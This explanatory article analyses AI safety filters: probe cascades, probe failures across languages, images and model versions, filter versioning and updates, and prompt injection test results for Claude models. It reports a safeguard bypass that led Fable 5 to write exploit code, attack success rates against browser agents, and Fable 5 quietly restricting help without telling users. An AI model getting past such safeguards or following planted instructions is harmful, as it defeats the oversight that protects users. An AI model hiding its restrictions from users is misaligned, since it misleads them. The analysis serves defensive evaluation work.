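
### A probe that decides what a stronger filter checks

Anthropic tested a two-stage system, called a cascade, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first stage, a linear probe monitors every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by training its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 further. The final score combines both:

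z = 0.55 × z from the probe + 0.45 × z from the classifier.

If the probe gives the gardener's question a score of 2.0 and the classifier gives it −3.0, the combined score is −0.25. The classifier's score outweighs the probe's because it is further from zero. Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe in the second stage because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than two external classifiers' errors overlapped with each other.

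The paper compares the system with a baseline in which a single exchange classifier checks all traffic, and with a cascade whose first stage is a small language model.

| System | Computing cost, baseline = 100 | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single exchange classifier | 100 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 18.5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 2.3 | 0.050% |

The paper's claim of a 40-fold reduction in compute comes from the last row, but the probe accounts for only part of that reduction. Moving to a cascade, with newer models and more efficient software, had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4, and the version with a probe cut it by a further factor of about 8. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the finished system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

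The 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, in which the filter ran on real traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. At these rates, roughly 55,000 of every million exchanges would reach the second stage and 500 would be flagged.

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any harmful ones. Anthropic also compares it with the 0.38% it reported for its first system of this kind, an 87% drop, but the rate is slightly higher than those of the two preceding systems in the table. The probe made the filter use much less compute but didn't reduce the number of flags.

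The saving doesn't seem to have weakened the protection. In about 198,000 attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, testers found one high-risk weakness in the cascade that uses a probe. They had found two in 226,000 attempts against the single exchange classifier. These counts are too small to rank the two systems.

### Receiving every input type, but not always detecting harm

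A probe avoids many of the coverage gaps that affect external filters. The guarded model has to convert everything it reads into activations, so the gardener's photo, the scanned page in her PDF and a voice message would all affect what the probe receives. The probe has no separate limit on file formats, so in the notation M − F, F can equal M.

But if the probe was trained only on written requests, a harmful photo may not change the activations in the way the probe detects. The same problem can arise with text much longer than the training examples.

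*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found this with very long prompts. The work, done at Google DeepMind, informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. The researchers tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect hacking, using only written requests. They trained the probes in the table below on short prompts, then tested them on long ones filled mostly with computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

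| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A plain average fails because the harmless tokens far outnumber the harmful ones. If 20 tokens have a z value of 4 and the other 99,980 have −2, the average is −1.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking only the highest-scoring tokens solves this but causes more false positives, since a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. The window of ten tokens is a compromise between these two methods. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

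Google's researchers also tested a cascade, with a different rule from Anthropic's. The probe classifies requests that it scores high or low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those in between. When 8% of requests went to Gemini, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either filter alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Alone, the ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

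### Probes on images and speech

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD: An Efficient Approach for AI Safety Moderation Across Languages and Modalities*, built probes for text, images and audio. They looked for the layer where a model's activations for a picture were most similar to those for its caption, or where its activations for speech were most similar to those for the transcript, and trained a small neural network on that layer's activations. Average accuracy was 88% on images and 93% on audio. Their filter shares its name with the OmniGuard guard model of Zhu, Wen and colleagues but works differently.

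These results show that probes can use activations to detect harm in images and speech, but not that a probe trained on text can do so. Verma and colleagues trained the image probe on about 3,500 image-question pairs and the audio probe on text-to-speech recordings. They also used a different guarded model for each input type. The image benchmarks consisted of harmful requests, so the 88% result is little evidence of how often the probe flags harmless ones.

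Research on how models process harmful images gives reason to doubt that a probe trained on text would be enough. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter Meta model, layers from about 9 to 20 responded differently to harmful and harmless text but showed no such difference for harmful images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) similarly reports that a model's safety mechanism mostly did not respond to a harmful picture if the accompanying question was harmless. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, explicitly harmful text reliably activated the computation linked to refusal, while risky combinations of image and text often did not.

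These three papers examined the models' own refusal mechanisms and did not test deployed probes. A probe trained on images might find a signal that the refusal mechanism doesn't use. Text training may carry over better to speech. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) found that a pattern separating harmful from harmless text largely carried over to spoken versions in one model, although these were word-for-word readings by software.

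### Probes in other languages

Even on English text, a probe may learn the wrong cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple methods based on short word sequences did about as well as the probes, and the probes performed poorly on new kinds of data.

This makes the evidence on other languages harder to interpret. Two 2026 papers measured the same ability and reached opposite conclusions. Both used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

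Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. A pattern in the models' activations, learned from the first group of languages, still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the second, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. Harmful prompts scored lower in the second group, so a threshold set on English could miss them. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold.

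Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that such tests are too easy because the harmless prompts look nothing like the harmful ones. With easy prompts, their English-trained probe scored at least 0.977 in all nine other languages. With harmless prompts that contained alarming words, like "How can I kill a Python process?", it still scored 0.993 in French, but only 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. A second model showed almost the same pattern.

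Poor machine translation explains some of the drop in Amharic, but probably not all of the differences between languages. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had translations of similar quality, yet the probe's score fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

The disagreement matters because the two problems need different remedies. A lower threshold can correct for scores that have all shifted downwards, but it can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones when their scores overlap, as they do at an AUROC of 0.561. A company serving Amharic speakers would need a better probe or an external filter that works well in Amharic, and it should test either one on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

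### What a new model version does to a probe

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of a particular model. In the toy example, activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 gave a score of 0.73. Suppose a new model version swaps the roles of the first and third numbers, so the same token produces 0.5, −1 and 2. With the old weights, z falls to −4.25 and the score to 0.01. The new model may represent the danger just as clearly, but the old probe no longer detects it.

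Sometimes the old probe can't run at all. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math has 3,584, so a probe made for one has the wrong number of weights for the other.

Probes don't always transfer well between related models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) took probes trained on chat models and tested them on the base models those chat models were built from. AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.72 for Mistral and from 1.00 to 0.70 for Llama.

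Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested transfer in the other direction, from base models to their successors, and found much less damage. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was a chat model, and the other had been trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The direction in the activations that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and −0.015 to +0.053 on another. A linear probe responds only to changes along its own weights, so part of the rotation may not have affected its score.

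However, AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, and a working filter also needs a threshold. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the successors that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. A company that checked only AUROC would conclude that the old probe still worked, and its users would get more false alarms.

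Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, also found that the threshold matters. Their filter compares a request's activations with stored examples from the same model. For a new model, Gemma 4 E2B, they kept the design but had to collect the examples again. With the old thresholds, F1 was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. Resetting only the thresholds, separately for each input type, raised F1 to 0.79 and 0.98.

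A company therefore has to retest its probe on each new model version, though it may not need to retrain it. The test should cover each input type and language the service supports, and the company should reset the thresholds even if the probe still ranks inputs as well as before. If the ranking has got worse, the company can reuse its labelled examples to retrain the probe, but it first has to run them through the new model to collect their activations.

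An external filter reads the content itself, so it can keep running unchanged when the guarded model changes. In a cascade, the second-stage classifier can also stay the same, but the old probe still determines which exchanges reach it. If the new model's activations lower the probe's scores, fewer harmful exchanges will reach the second stage, and the flag rate may fall, which would look like an improvement.

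## How a deployed filter is updated

A deployed filter's weights stay the same between releases, and it doesn't learn from the traffic it checks. The developer who uses it or the company that made it can still change its behaviour, and how long this takes depends on what the change requires.

| Change | What it requires | Usual time | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a threshold | A new setting | Minutes | The developer, if the filter returns scores or has sensitivity settings, otherwise its maker |
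| Rewriting a policy that the filter reads at run time | New written rules | About an hour for a first version | The developer |
| Retraining on new data | Labelled examples, training and tests | Weeks to months | The filter's maker |
| Adding an input type | New components, training data and interface fields | Months or longer | The filter's maker |

These times leave out the developer's own testing. Willner (2026) gives the figure of an hour in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* and contrasts it with the weeks or months that people need to relabel data for an older kind of classifier. Willner co-founded a company that sells filters with run-time policies, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison.

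There is less evidence on new input types, because companies rarely publish when they started work on one. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the filter launched in early 2025 and gained image screening in June 2026, almost 17 months later. OpenAI's moderation model still had no audio support two years after its release.

Moving a threshold is quick, but it doesn't help a filter recognise anything new. Suppose a new kind of harmful message scores only 0.05 because the training data contained nothing like it. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would flag it, but would also flag every harmless message that scores 0.05 or more.

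Some filters also let developers make exceptions without retraining. In September 2026, Google added a preview feature to Model Armor that lets them list words, phrases and text patterns to reduce false positives. A pest-control company might list "kill the colony". A broad exception could also suppress a correct detection.

Filter makers can retrain their models as part of routine software updates. *Container version* (2026), a March changelog from the filter maker Lakera, lists a prompt injection model retrained on new attack variants and a content moderation model updated with customer feedback. Customers who run the software on their own servers get these improvements only after installing the new version, so they may control when an update takes effect.

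### How Anthropic changed the filters around Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a model's filters changing while the model itself stayed the same. Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

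Anthropic reports that the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company trained a new classifier to block this behaviour and announced it on June 30, 18 days after the order, when the government lifted the controls. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

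The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic gave no comparable figure for others. The security benefit may also have been small. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code, so an attacker blocked on Fable 5 could have used one of those instead. The new classifier might also stop more dangerous variants of the technique, which would be a better reason to accept the extra false positives.

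Eighteen days is probably faster than usual. Anthropic couldn't offer the product during the suspension, and in the month before launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

The biology filter changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use the model for other work while the company refined the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, describes the update:

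1. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the collection of rules that separates allowed content from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

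In Anthropic's tests, the update led to about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model takes over. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results or symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

The 85% drop, like the 55% drop reported for Fable 5.2, is in all blocks, not only false positives. If the old classifier triggered on 1,000 requests, including 100 that Anthropic wants to block, a new one that triggers on 150 could catch all 100 or only 70. Anthropic's check in the last step makes it more likely that the new classifier catches all 100, but the company did not publish a miss rate.

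The filters changed but the product name did not, so any test result for Fable 5 needs to include the test date. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Fable 5 sent 8% to 9% of tasks to a weaker model. Repeating that test after August 7 could give a lower figure even if Fable 5 itself had not changed.

Anthropic's Fable 5 originally limited help with developing rival frontier models without telling the user. Soon after the launch, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make this safeguard visible. This kind of change can leave the classifier and its threshold as they are, because it affects only what happens after a detection.

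### Filters that take their rules at run time

Anthropic's biology update took weeks partly because the classifier learned its rules in training. Some guard models instead receive the rules together with the content they check, so a developer can change the rules by editing text.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that anyone can download. The developer supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before labeling the text. Shieldstral, Mistral's guard model, takes a yes-or-no question instead of a longer policy and answers without writing out any reasoning.

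Suppose a gardening forum wants to allow questions about killing slugs but not about poisoning pets. With Shieldstral, the moderator could ask, "Does this message seek advice on poisoning a pet?" The model calculates one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the filter converts them into a score:

score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no).

If the numbers are 2.1 for "yes" and 1.3 for "no", the score is 0.69, which is above the model's usual threshold of 0.5. If the forum later bans advice on killing hedgehogs too, the moderator adds another question without changing the weights.

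Willner's example was a filter for requests to undress or sexualise real people in photos. He spent about half an hour on a first draft and another half hour on difficult cases. He had not tried the filter on a second set of examples and expected it to be somewhat less accurate there. The hour covers writing the rules but little of the testing a company would want before using the filter to block anyone.

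### How Mistral tested adaptability

A guard model that accepts new rules may not follow them. It could flag anything that looks harmful, whatever rules the developer gives it. Mistral designed the adaptability test in *Shieldstral* to detect this.

The researchers wrote 90 fixed questions, one for each of 52 narrow categories, 26 broader ones and 12 that were broader still. A language model then wrote pairs of texts, one breaking the rule in the question and the other breaking a neighbouring rule. For a question about physical violence, the second text might describe a kidnapping. That text is harmful, but the correct answer is still "no". A different language model checked the labels, and the researchers discarded the examples that failed.

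The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest F1, at 94.1%. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Safety scored 91.8% and Shieldstral 91.3%. Shieldstral is the smallest of the three and produces a single token. The other two generate their reasoning first, which takes more time and computing power.

These scores look less impressive beside a simple baseline. On a similar set of examples that Mistral used during development, a version of its model with no safety training flagged nothing and was correct 37.8% of the time. The other 62.2% of the examples must therefore have broken the rule in question. A filter that flagged everything would have a precision of 62.2% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 would be

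2 × 0.622 × 1 ÷ (0.622 + 1) = 0.77, or 77%.

If the final test had a similar mix, Shieldstral's 91.3% is about 14 points better than flagging everything.

The model's ability to follow new rules also depended on its training data. When trained only on publicly available safety data, the model had an F1 of 61.1% on the development set, below that baseline. Adding texts written by a language model, each paired with one question that matched it and one that nearly did, raised the F1 to 84.4%. A developer may still need a retrained filter if their rules require finer distinctions than the filter was trained to make.

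Mistral designed the test categories separately from the training categories. None of the 52 narrow test categories exactly matches a training category, but ten of the twelve broadest have a rough counterpart. The test is therefore better evidence that a filter can handle familiar harms grouped in new ways than that it can recognise a new kind of harm.

The breadth of a rule may also affect a filter's score. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 90.1% and 94.5% on separate questions about hate speech and discrimination, but 65.0% on a question about the broader category that contains both. Shieldstral scored 93.9% on that broader question. The examples differed between questions, so the broader wording may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a developer should test each rule separately instead of relying on the 94.1% average.

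OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* used a stricter measure, in which the model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if its labels were right under all of them. A model that is right 95% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get credit for only about 77% of texts (0.95⁵). On this measure, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard beat GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard's computing needs and delay can make it impractical to run on all traffic.

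### The same image under different policies

Mistral's adaptability test contained only text. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on images in *PolicyShiftGuard*, and existing filters did much worse. They paired 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 test cases. One policy might allow nudity in medical education, while another blocks it everywhere to protect children. Nearly every image had to be blocked under some policies and allowed under others.

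The researchers reported F1 and the Policy Shift Score, on which a model earns points only when it correctly changes its decision as the policy changes. This table gives both scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the two halves of the benchmark.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7 billion parameters) | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
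| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7 billion parameters) | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL and GPT-5.4 have almost the same F1, but GPT-5.4 is far better at following the policy. A model can reach a moderate F1 by blocking nearly everything. For example, one small general-purpose model had an F1 of 65.9 on half of the benchmark, but an accuracy of 50% and a Policy Shift Score of 2.0.

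The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs of policies that require opposite decisions about the same image. It still had a Policy Shift Score of 70.4 on policies held out of its training, so it hadn't merely memorised the rules. The researchers did not test Shieldstral, which accepts images and might do better than the older filters. Shieldstral's 91.3% on text may not carry over to images when a developer changes the rules at run time.

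New rules also can't make a filter accept a new type of input. The gpt-oss-safeguard models accept only text, so a policy that bans photos of weapons would have no effect on a photo. Shieldstral can apply a new question to images the day the question is written because Mistral built the model with a vision encoder. It can't process sound, so it couldn't apply a question about tone of voice to a recording.

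### Fixed versions and automatic updates

Developers who set their own thresholds need to know when a filter changes. Companies deal with this by offering fixed versions, aliases or both. An alias is a name, such as "latest", that the company can point to a new version at any time.

OpenAI lists only one snapshot of its moderation model, so choosing between that snapshot and the alias "omni-moderation-latest" makes little practical difference today. After an upgrade, a developer who uses the alias would get the new model automatically. The code samples in OpenAI's moderation guide all use the alias, so anyone who copies them accepts future upgrades by default.

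After an upgrade, developers may have to recalibrate their thresholds, for example by running both versions on the same labelled messages. Suppose a forum has 1,000 harmless messages, and at a threshold of 0.60 the old version flags 10 of them and the new one flags 2. Lowering the new version's threshold to 0.45 might make it flag 10 as well. The forum can then compare how many harmful messages each version misses at the same false positive rate. Otherwise, it might mistake a general drop in scores for an improvement in accuracy.

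AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* uses "version" differently, to mean a snapshot that the developer takes of a guardrail, including its settings. The developer can compare versions and switch between them, so a bad threshold change is easy to undo. AWS does not promise on that page to keep the classifiers behind those settings unchanged.

AWS separately lets developers choose between two tiers of some filters. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish, while the Standard tier supports many more languages and detects harmful content inside computer code, such as in comments and variable names. A developer can therefore extend a filter's coverage by switching to Standard. AWS suggests staying on Classic if the thresholds for the check that compares answers with source material were set for Classic and haven't been tested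 on Standard. It recommends that developers who switch start with less important applications.

Model Armor has the most detailed system of the three. Since May 25, 2026, developers have been able to choose a numbered version or an alias. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* describes four stages:

| Stage | Meaning | Version in most regions, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | Newest protections, with frequent updates | v4 |
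| Stable | Default, meant for live services | v3 |
| Legacy | Earlier version, available for 90 more days | v1, v2 |
| Retired | No longer available, replaced by Stable | None yet |

The same stage name can refer to different versions in different regions. In Seoul, the Stable version was still v1, from January 2025, while in Tokyo the Stable version was v3, from May 2026. A company with services in both cities could select "Stable" in each and get filters released 16 months apart.

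A version number also gives less protection from change than Google suggests when it says that choosing one ensures "fixed, unchanged behavior". Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists later changes to existing versions. In July 2026, Google upgraded v3's checks for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, which apparently changed the filters of developers who had already selected v3. In November, it changed how v4 detects prompt injection. The version setting has no effect on two of Model Armor's filters, which look for sensitive data and malicious links.

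Developers using Google's Model Armor cannot keep an old filter version indefinitely. Google plans to retire v1 and v2 on December 17, 2026 in most regions, and will then apply the Stable version to any application that still requests them. Each response includes the filter version that produced it, which makes the change easier to trace. If a service's false positives suddenly double, the developer can check its records to see whether the version number changed that day, though an update within a version would be harder to spot.

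### Stability against faster protection

An automatic update can break a service that worked the day before. For example, a software company that used Fable 5 before the June suspension could have had more of its ordinary debugging requests blocked when the model returned in July. Automatic updates also complicate audits, because a later test may not reproduce the filter's original decision to block a customer.

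Keeping an old version also leaves known weaknesses unfixed. Google released v3 of Model Armor in May with better detection of prompt injection, but did not make it the Stable version until September 18, 116 days later. Developers who wanted the improvement sooner had to change the default setting and choose v3 themselves. Google says it may promote a version sooner if customers need protection from a critical threat.

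Planned update dates can also change. Google first announced that v3 would become Stable on August 31, then said it would happen by September 25. Teams using the alias knew in advance that the model would change, but could not rely on the announced date.

For most services, the best compromise is to keep a fixed version in use and run the new one beside it on the same traffic, recording its decisions without acting on them. The team can then adjust the new version's thresholds and switch when its results are acceptable. A serious bypass justifies a faster switch, even if it causes more false positives for a few weeks. With Model Armor, a developer can set this up with two templates (saved groups of settings), one for each version. All filters in a template share one version, so a developer who wants the new prompt injection filter but the old hate speech filter also needs two templates.

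Anthropic's users had no such trial period in June, because the company updated the classifier for everyone when it restored access. Letting customers keep the old classifier would have left the reported bypass open. For this reason, letting customers choose a version is a poor fit for a shared filter against severe misuse and a much better fit for a forum's insult filter.

### New coverage arrives with a release

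When a filter's maker adds support for a new input type, developers may have to change their applications to use it. Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* explains that the company's cloud filter checks images only in version 1.1.0. The developer must request that version, send the images in a new input format, and turn content moderation on.

Once the feature is on, Oracle accepts up to five JPEG, PNG or WebP images per request, each up to 170 megapixels. The filter returns one overall score and a field showing whether the text, an image or both contributed to it, which makes it easier to see whether a flag came from the new image coverage.

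Model Armor's release notes show coverage growing in steps:

| Date | New coverage |
|---|---|
| May 28, 2025 | Up to 2,000 tokens of text in all filters |
| June 8, 2025 | Text in Word, PowerPoint and Excel files |
| July 28, 2025 | Up to 10,000 tokens for prompt injection |
| June 25, 2026 | Images, as a preview |
| August 25, 2026 | Up to 65,536 tokens for prompt injection, harmful topics and CSAM |

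Google counts about four characters per token, so a sixteen-page safety sheet with 38,400 characters has about 9,600 tokens. That was almost five times Model Armor's limit in May 2025, but two months later the sheet would have just fit within the prompt injection filter's limit.

Changing how the service handles requests can also close a gap. Until February 27, 2026, Model Armor skipped a message if it detected a language other than the one the application had specified. An application that labelled everything as English could therefore have let Spanish messages through unchecked. Since then, Model Armor has checked such messages using the specified language, although a wrong label might still make the check less accurate.

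A new feature can become available on different dates depending on how developers access the filter. Google announced image screening for Model Armor on June 25 and added it to the web console on July 1. Google Cloud's *Version history* for one of the code libraries used to call Model Armor lists image support on July 6. The same library gained fields for choosing a filter version only on October 21, almost five months after Google introduced versions.

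In its May 2026 overview, Google Cloud described Model Armor's integrations with other Google products as text-only, except for documents in Gemini Enterprise. By August, it had updated the overview to say that Model Armor's direct interface accepted documents and images, but the integrations had gained no new input types.

Model Armor's coverage of Gemini Enterprise appears to have grown. In May, the overview stated that the filter checked only the user's first prompt and the final answer. The August version adds intermediate steps, such as web search results. Google's release notes for those months don't mention the change, so the company may have extended the filter without announcing it or corrected an outdated description.

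## How safety learned in training changes between model versions

The safety behavior a model learns in training is stored in the same weights as everything else it learns, so a new version can become safer in one respect and less safe in another, sometimes by accident.

### How training produces a refusal

Companies usually start with examples. Each pairs a harmful request with a good refusal, and training adjusts the weights to make that refusal more likely. The quantity that training reduces is

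loss = −ln(probability of the example answer).

If the model gives the refusal a probability of 5%, the loss is 3.0. At 95%, it is 0.05.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model doesn't need a written answer to copy. Anthropic uses this method against prompt injection. It plants instructions in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to follow them, even when they look official or urgent. If a page listed the local rules on pesticides near wells and also told Claude to email the gardener's address to a stranger, an attempt that reported the rules and ignored the instruction would earn the reward.

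A toy example shows why this training can apply to several input types at once. Suppose a model represents the harmfulness of a request as a number h between 0 and 1, and calculates a refusal score:

r = 6h − 3.

The sigmoid function turns r into a probability of refusing. A plainly harmful typed request has an h of 1, so r is 3 and the model refuses 95% of the time. A harmless one has an h of 0, so r is −3 and the model refuses 5% of the time. Training sets the 6 and the −3, although a real model spreads the equivalent over a huge number of weights.

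Once encoded, photos and speech pass through the same layers as text, so model-side safety can apply to everything the model reads, though not always with the same strength. If a harmful photo also produces an h near 1, the model will refuse it without a separate safety encoder or any training on that kind of photo. But if the photo produces an h of only 0.3, r is −1.2 and the model refuses 23% of the time, even if it can describe the photo perfectly.

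### The same request as text, image and speech

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* measured refusals in ten models that read text and images. It combined three kinds of typed question with eight image conditions, including a blank image and no image. When the question itself was harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time under every image condition. Others refused less consistently. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, refused 90.7% of harmful questions sent alone and 76.9% of those sent with a harmful image.

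The models were much less consistent when the harmful content was in the picture. When a harmful photo came with a neutral question, the models refused between 10% and 93% of the time, depending on the model. They refused pictures of harmful written text 61% to 100% of the time, probably because they read the words and responded as they would to typed text.

When a harmful image came with a harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. This isn't necessarily a failure, because someone who asks what colour the car is in a photo of a shooting should usually get an answer. The researchers also counted refusals of harmless questions as errors.

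*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching an irrelevant image to an otherwise identical request affected refusals. Each condition had 100 prompts, so a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The researchers also counted empty responses as refusals, so a block by a provider's filter would count as a refusal by the model.

For speech, the evidence comes from harmful answers rather than refusals. *RedVox* (2026) found that spoken requests were the most likely to get an unsafe or controversial response, at 10% to 44% across the models tested. Requests involving stereotypes had the highest rates of controversial responses, so these figures don't show how often the models would help with something like a weapon.

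The researchers also sent typed requests with and without a recording of silence or noise. Adding the recording increased harmful responses by as much as 20% for Voxtral, a speech model from Mistral. The words were the same in both versions, so the model's refusals must have depended partly on the form of the input.

However, images don't always make a request more effective. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models on 726 adversarial prompts in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Half of the prompts were text only. The other half combined text with an image, and each had a text-only equivalent. Human raters judged the answers.

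| Model | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–20% | 19–20% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen Omni | 33.5% | 35.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |

With 363 prompts in each format, the differences for the first three models are too small to support firm conclusions. Mistral's Pixtral Large did worse on text alone. The researchers used the companies' own interfaces, so the results may reflect filters as well as the models' training.

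Ford and colleagues also tested each model's predecessor and concluded that safety had improved in some families and declined in others. Their figures for this comparison conflict. For text-only prompts to OpenAI's models, they report rates that rise from 4.3% to 26.2% but describe the change as a 4% decrease. The conflict makes the reported changes between generations unusable, though the results for the newer models can still be used.

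### Prompt injection from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. It includes a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and the chance of succeeding in a single attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%.

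Both Claude models ran without added safeguards, so the improvement came from the models themselves. Comparisons with other companies' models are less certain, because Gray Swan tested those models through public interfaces that may include filters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.5 at 20.8%, so a new version doesn't always bring an improvement.

Anthropic also tested its models as browser agents in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. It ran them first without safeguards and then in auto mode, which combines probes that look for planted instructions in tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These are the results with the models' written reasoning turned on:

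| Model | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | Attacks that succeeded in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credits the model in its headline, but the article explains that the result of zero successful attacks depends on auto mode. Without safeguards, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The first column is the better measure of training, and it shows a large improvement over Opus 4.8. In auto mode, the two models barely differ, because only one of 1,290 attacks succeeded even against Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%.

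Other versions have made no progress or got worse. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 was no more resistant than Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's older browser test. According to VentureBeat, attacks had a 5.9% success rate against Mythos Preview in the system card for Opus 4.8, which also used 129 browser scenarios. The rate against its successor, Mythos 5, was 29.7% in the Mythos 5 card. Both cards give a rate of 31.5% for Opus 4.8, which suggests that the test was the same and that resistance fell between the two Mythos versions.

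A model's resistance to attacks can also vary by task. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The input type may explain part of this gap, since models often read screens as images, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

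### How filters can distort tests of the model

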